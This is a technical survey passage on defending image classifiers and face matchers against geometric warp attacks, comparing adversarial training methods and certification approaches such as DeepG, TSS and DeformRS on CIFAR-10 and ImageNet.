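*Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) defines $D$ by setting separate limits on a few whole-image changes. Digits and CIFAR-10 photographs can shift by up to 3 pixels in each direction, turn by up to 30 degrees and slant by up to 20 degrees, and their width and height can each change by up to 40%. Because the limits are independent, $D$ includes an image that is 40% wider, 40% shorter and rotated by 30 degrees. But whole-image warps don't move one feature relative to another, and alignment undoes many of those in $D$.

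Barbany Mayor searches for harmful warps by randomly changing the worst one found so far for each photograph and keeping the new version if the network does worse on it. The search needs no gradients, only a way to check whether a warp belongs to $D$, so a defender could use a set with no simple formula, such as all warps that move no landmark by more than three pixels, keep the eyes level and never fold the image.

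$D$ has a limit for faces that matters less for everyday objects. The two sisters differ only in the width of their noses, say 20 and 24 pixels. If $D$ lets a nose grow or shrink by 2 pixels, both photographs can be warped into the same image with a 22-pixel nose, and the network must learn to recognise both women in it. This will probably move their embeddings closer together and make the matcher accept one sister as the other. A larger $D$ protects better against dodging but makes false accepts between lookalikes more likely. Most people also differ in skin and colouring, so the conflict is usually milder than in this example.

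### Warps and noise together

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, let the attacker warp the image and then add noise. They limit each pixel's shift to about 1% of the image width, which is 0.3 pixels on a CIFAR-10 photograph and would be 1.1 pixels on a 112-pixel face crop. They don't require the warp to be smooth, so neighbouring pixels can move in opposite directions.

In each step, the attack computes the gradient for every pixel's shift and rescales it to a fixed length. For example, with a step size of 0.1, a gradient of (0.03, 0.04) becomes a move of (0.06, 0.08) pixels. The attack then shortens any shift that exceeds the budget, warps the photograph again and takes an ordinary PGD step on the noise. Training worked much worse when the attack updated the shifts and the noise from a single calculation, with 23.8% accuracy under the combined attack compared with 53.1%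 for the two-stage version.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. "Multi-step" and "one-step" refer to the number of attack steps during training, and all the test attacks took 20 steps:

| Training | Unaltered | Noise | Warp | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step, noise only | 85.7% | 44.9% | 45.6% | 11.6% |
| Multi-step, warps only | 91.0% | 18.7% | 70.8% | 13.4% |
| Multi-step, both | 76.4% | 50.4% | 60.2% | 29.6% |
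| One-step, noise only | 91.1% | 58.4% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| One-step, both | 92.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% | 53.1% |

In the multi-step rows, joint training scores 14.6 points higher than noise training under warps and 9.3 points lower on unaltered photographs. Training on warps alone still protects better against warps than joint training does. Joint training also took 300 passes through the data, compared with 100 for noise training.

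The one-step results are less reliable, although they look better in every column. When Zhang and Wang raised the number of noise steps from 20 to 100, accuracy fell from 64.0% to 52.7%. They don't report a 100-step warp attack, so the 68.0% is probably too high as well. Their single-calculation variant also scored higher under FGSM (95.5%) than on unaltered photographs (91.8%), which means the attack was following misleading gradients.

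The results are more convincing for a network trained on smaller budgets, with 2 levels of noise and shifts of 0.1 pixels. Under the full-size test attacks, its accuracy against noise fell only slightly, from 68.7% at 20 steps to 67.5% at 100, and its accuracy against warps was 68.0%. The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, where one-step joint training scored 28.6% under warps, compared with 24.6% for multi-step noise training.

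### Limiting a learned distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, don't specify a kind of change at all. Their training allows any altered image $\tilde x$ whose LPIPS distance from the original is at most $\varepsilon$, whether a warp, noise or a colour change produced the difference. The attack changes the pixels freely to maximise

$$L(\tilde x)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\tilde x)-\varepsilon\big)$$

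so it pays no penalty until it exceeds the limit.

LPIPS suits this purpose because it gives similar distances to noisy and warped images that look about equally altered. Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original and an altered photograph for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who answered "different".

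Laidlaw and colleagues trained two versions. One measures LPIPS with a fixed network called AlexNet, and the other uses the network in training. The table compares them with networks trained on a single attack. ImageNet-100 is a set of larger photographs in 100 categories:

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, stAdv | ImageNet-100, unaltered | ImageNet-100, stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ noise | 86.8% | 4.8% | 81.7% | 4.6% |
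| L2 noise | 85.0% | 7.8% | 75.3% | 22.8% |
| stAdv | 86.2% | 53.9% | 77.1% | 65.3% |
| LPIPS, own network | 82.4% | 46.4% | 72.6% | 51.3% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 71.6% | 64.5% | 75.7% | 39.0% |

Neither LPIPS version was trained on stAdv, yet both resisted it far better than the noise-trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet version resisted stAdv better than the network trained on it, although the AlexNet version was 14.6 points less accurate on unaltered photographs. On ImageNet-100, training on stAdv worked best.

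These networks are still far from robust to every small LPIPS change. A stronger version of the training attack cut their accuracy to 2.1–9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 1.6–2.4% on ImageNet-100. stAdv covers only a small part of the set of permitted changes, so networks that resist it may still fail against other subtle warps. For a matcher, the set could also include warps that turn one sister's face into the other's.

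### Landmark-warped faces as training data

Training on warped faces is simpler for a landmark detector than for a matcher, because the warp determines the correct landmark positions whether or not the face still shows the same person. If a warp moves the tip of the nose three pixels to the right, the correct position for that landmark moves by the same amount.

*Robust Facial Landmark Detection via Aggregation on Geometrically Manipulated Faces* uses the landmark attack to improve landmark detection. It makes five warped copies of each face, whose embeddings must differ from one another by a set distance. No landmark may move by more than 5% of the width of the face box. The detector finds the landmarks in all five copies, maps them back to the original face by reversing each warp, and takes a weighted average of their positions.

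On a standard test collection, the detector that combined several warped copies of each face had an average error of 3.05% of the distance between the eyes. A detector trained on the same warped faces without combining copies had an error of 4.63%, and one trained on a single warped copy per face had 4.80%, so most of the improvement comes from averaging. Making the warps adversarial adds little. On a second collection, grouped adversarial warps gave an error of 1.59% of the face size, compared with 1.64% for random movements and resizings of the same features.

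Better landmarks could help a matcher align difficult faces. But the paper measures accuracy on ordinary photographs, so it doesn't show that the detector resists attacks.

### Bounding every pixel

A stronger attack than the one tested can lower any of these accuracies. A certificate is a proof that no warp in a stated set changes the network's answer for a given photograph. Certified accuracy is the share of test photographs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate.

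*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, which covers rotation, scaling, shifting and slanting. As an image rotates, the value of each pixel follows a curve. DeepG bounds this curve with one straight line below it and one above.

Balunović and colleagues sample one pixel of a handwritten digit at five rotation angles $\varphi$ between 0 and $\pi/4$ (45 degrees), and its value falls from 0.98 to 0.44. The best line under these five points is $1.07-0.9\varphi$, but the pixel's value might dip below it between samples. DeepG uses the fastest rate at which the value can change to prove that any dip is at most 0.08. Lowering the line by 0.08 plus a tolerance of 0.02 gives $0.97-0.9\varphi$, which lies below the pixel's value at every angle in this range.

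A separate program then carries the lines for all pixels through the network and checks whether the right label always has the highest score. The lines also allow many images that no rotation can produce, so a failed proof doesn't mean that a harmful rotation exists.

DeepG certified 87.8% of the CIFAR-10 photographs that the network classified correctly, or about 62.5% of all the photographs in the test, for all rotations of up to 10 degrees. A method that used a fixed range for each pixel instead of sloping lines certified only 28.4% of the correctly classified photographs. The network had about 45,000 neurons, which makes it far smaller than a modern face matcher.

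Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, made the method much faster. They proved that the best line always touches at least one sampled point, so their system, Super-DeepG, can try every candidate with a simple formula. It also handles all pixels at once on a graphics processor. On 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, both systems certified 65% for rotations of up to 10 degrees, but Super-DeepG took under 8 seconds per photograph, compared with about 40 minutes for the earlier system. Super-DeepG also certified 18% of photographs from TinyImageNet, a harder collection, for rotations of up to 5 degrees.

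*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) follows the curves more closely with several line segments. On digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, it certified 91% when the proof covered 6 degrees at a time, compared with 86% for Super-DeepG. But Cohen and colleagues reached 98% by splitting the range into steps of 1 degree, and still took less time.

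### Random warps and a vote

Randomised smoothing offers another kind of certificate, which works for larger networks. The system makes many randomly altered copies of a photograph, classifies each one and returns the label with the most votes. The certificate applies to this vote, not to the underlying network.

Suppose the random alteration is a sideways shift drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes and $p_B$ an upper bound on the runner-up's share. No sideways shift smaller than

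$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the two terms are 2.33 and −2.33, so $R\approx2.33\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 2 pixels, the certificate covers shifts of up to about 4.7 pixels.

The formula assumes the worst case. If 1% of the random shifts give the wrong label, it assumes they are exactly the shifts of more than $2.33\sigma$ in one direction. Moving the photograph by $2.33\sigma$ in that direction then gives half the random copies the wrong label, which ties the vote. A larger $\sigma$ makes the radius larger for the same vote, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers $p_A$.

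This argument works only if the attacker's shift and the random shift add up to a single shift. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, point out that rotations don't add up exactly. Turning a photograph by 15 degrees twice blends its pixels twice, so the result differs slightly from one turn of 30 degrees.

TSS therefore uses random shifts only to certify shifts. For rotation and scaling, it turns or resizes the photograph by many closely spaced amounts and adds random noise to the pixels of each version. The vote then certifies an L2 ball around each version. If these balls contain every image in between, the whole range is safe. A pixel-norm proof can therefore cover a warp, but it needs hundreds of small balls. Li and colleagues give an example with 556 angles per photograph. The number of balls grows quickly when the warp has more parameters. Testing ten values for each of GFLM's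 17 parameters would take $10^{17}$ balls.

### Noise on the warp's own parameters

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) adds random noise to the warp's parameters, such as rotation angle and scale. For rotation and scaling, the noise is uniform between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, which gives a certified radius of $\lambda(p_A-p_B)$. With $\lambda=18$ degrees and vote shares of $p_A=90\%$ and $p_B=10\%$, the certificate covers rotations of up to 14.4 degrees.

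| Method | Rotation, CIFAR-10 | Rotation, larger photographs | Scaling, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-DeepG | 65.0% (±10°) | 18.0% (±5°, TinyImageNet) | not comparable |
| TSS | 70.6% (±10°) | 30.4% (±30°, ImageNet) | 58.8% (±30%) |
| DeformRS | 91.8% (±10°) | 39.0% (±10°, ImageNet) | 90.3% (±20%) |

The methods were tested on different networks and photographs, and their guarantees differ. Super-DeepG's proofs are certain, while each TSS or DeformRS certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong because it relies on a sample of random copies.

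DeformRS also assumes a more limited attacker. Its proof adds the attacker's angle to the random angle and then rotates the original photograph once. If someone uploads a file that is already rotated, the system rotates it a second time, and the proof doesn't account for the extra blending. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that their results aren't directly comparable with TSS's and DeepG's because the threat models differ. The 91.8% is therefore weak evidence that DeformRS would protect a face search service better than TSS.

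Another version of DeformRS adds random noise to the shift of every pixel, so it covers any displacement field, including those of stAdv. It certified 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs at a radius of 2 pixels, but this radius limits the L2 norm of the whole field. One pixel can therefore move by 2 pixels if the others stay still, but all 1,024 pixels can move together by only 0.06 pixels (2/32). At the same radius on a face crop, a nose region of 20 by 20 pixels could move by 0.1 pixels.

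A middle course is to describe the field with a few smooth waves. Alfarra and colleagues used waves set by eight numbers and certified 80% of CIFAR-10 photographs against changes to those numbers within a radius of 0.2. The waves are too broad to move a nose without also moving the eyes and mouth.

The parameters could instead be landmark positions. If the random shifts had a standard deviation of 1 pixel and 99% of the votes agreed, the radius would be 2.33 pixels for all 136 landmark coordinates together. That would allow the nine nose landmarks to move by 0.78 pixels each, or all 68 landmarks by 0.28 pixels each. The second warp would still be a problem, because two landmark warps in a row rarely equal one warp with the summed shifts.

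### From labels to similarity scores

All these certificates compare the scores of fixed labels, whereas an open-set matcher compares a single similarity score with a threshold $\tau$.

The simplest change is to compare each random copy of the uploaded photograph with the reference photograph, record "match" or "no match", and take the majority result. With only two outcomes, $p_B=1-p_A$ and the radius becomes $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is again $2.33\sigma$ if 99% of the copies give the same result. The certificate applies to that pair of photographs and that threshold, so every comparison needs its own certificate.

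A search through a gallery also needs scores to rank the candidates. The system could average the cosine similarity over the random copies and use an argument from the DeformRS proofs: a function with a limited slope can't change much over a short distance. Averaging over normal noise limits the slope of any score between −1 and 1 to $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, or about $0.80/\sigma$. If the average score is $\bar s$, a match is safe from any warp smaller than

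$$R=\frac{\bar s-\tau}{0.80}\,\sigma$$

For a score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.36, this is $0.30\sigma$, about an eighth of the radius from a 99% vote.

DeepG would need a different final check. If $e$ is the reference embedding, scaled to length 1, the program must prove that

$$e\cdot f(x')-\tau\,\lVert f(x')\rVert>0$$

for every image $x'$ within the pixel bounds. The first term is a simple weighted sum, but the length of the embedding is a curved function that needs bounds of its own.

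With any smoothing method, the operator has to set the threshold using smoothed scores for pairs of different people, because random warping changes those scores too. The false accept rate at the old threshold would be unknown.

The computation may be manageable with fewer random copies than the 100,000 per image that Alfarra and colleagues used, which would take 100 seconds at a millisecond each. If the system returns "match" for all of 1,000 copies, the operator can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about $2.46\sigma$. Pairs with mixed results would get a small radius or none, and an official could examine those photographs by eye.
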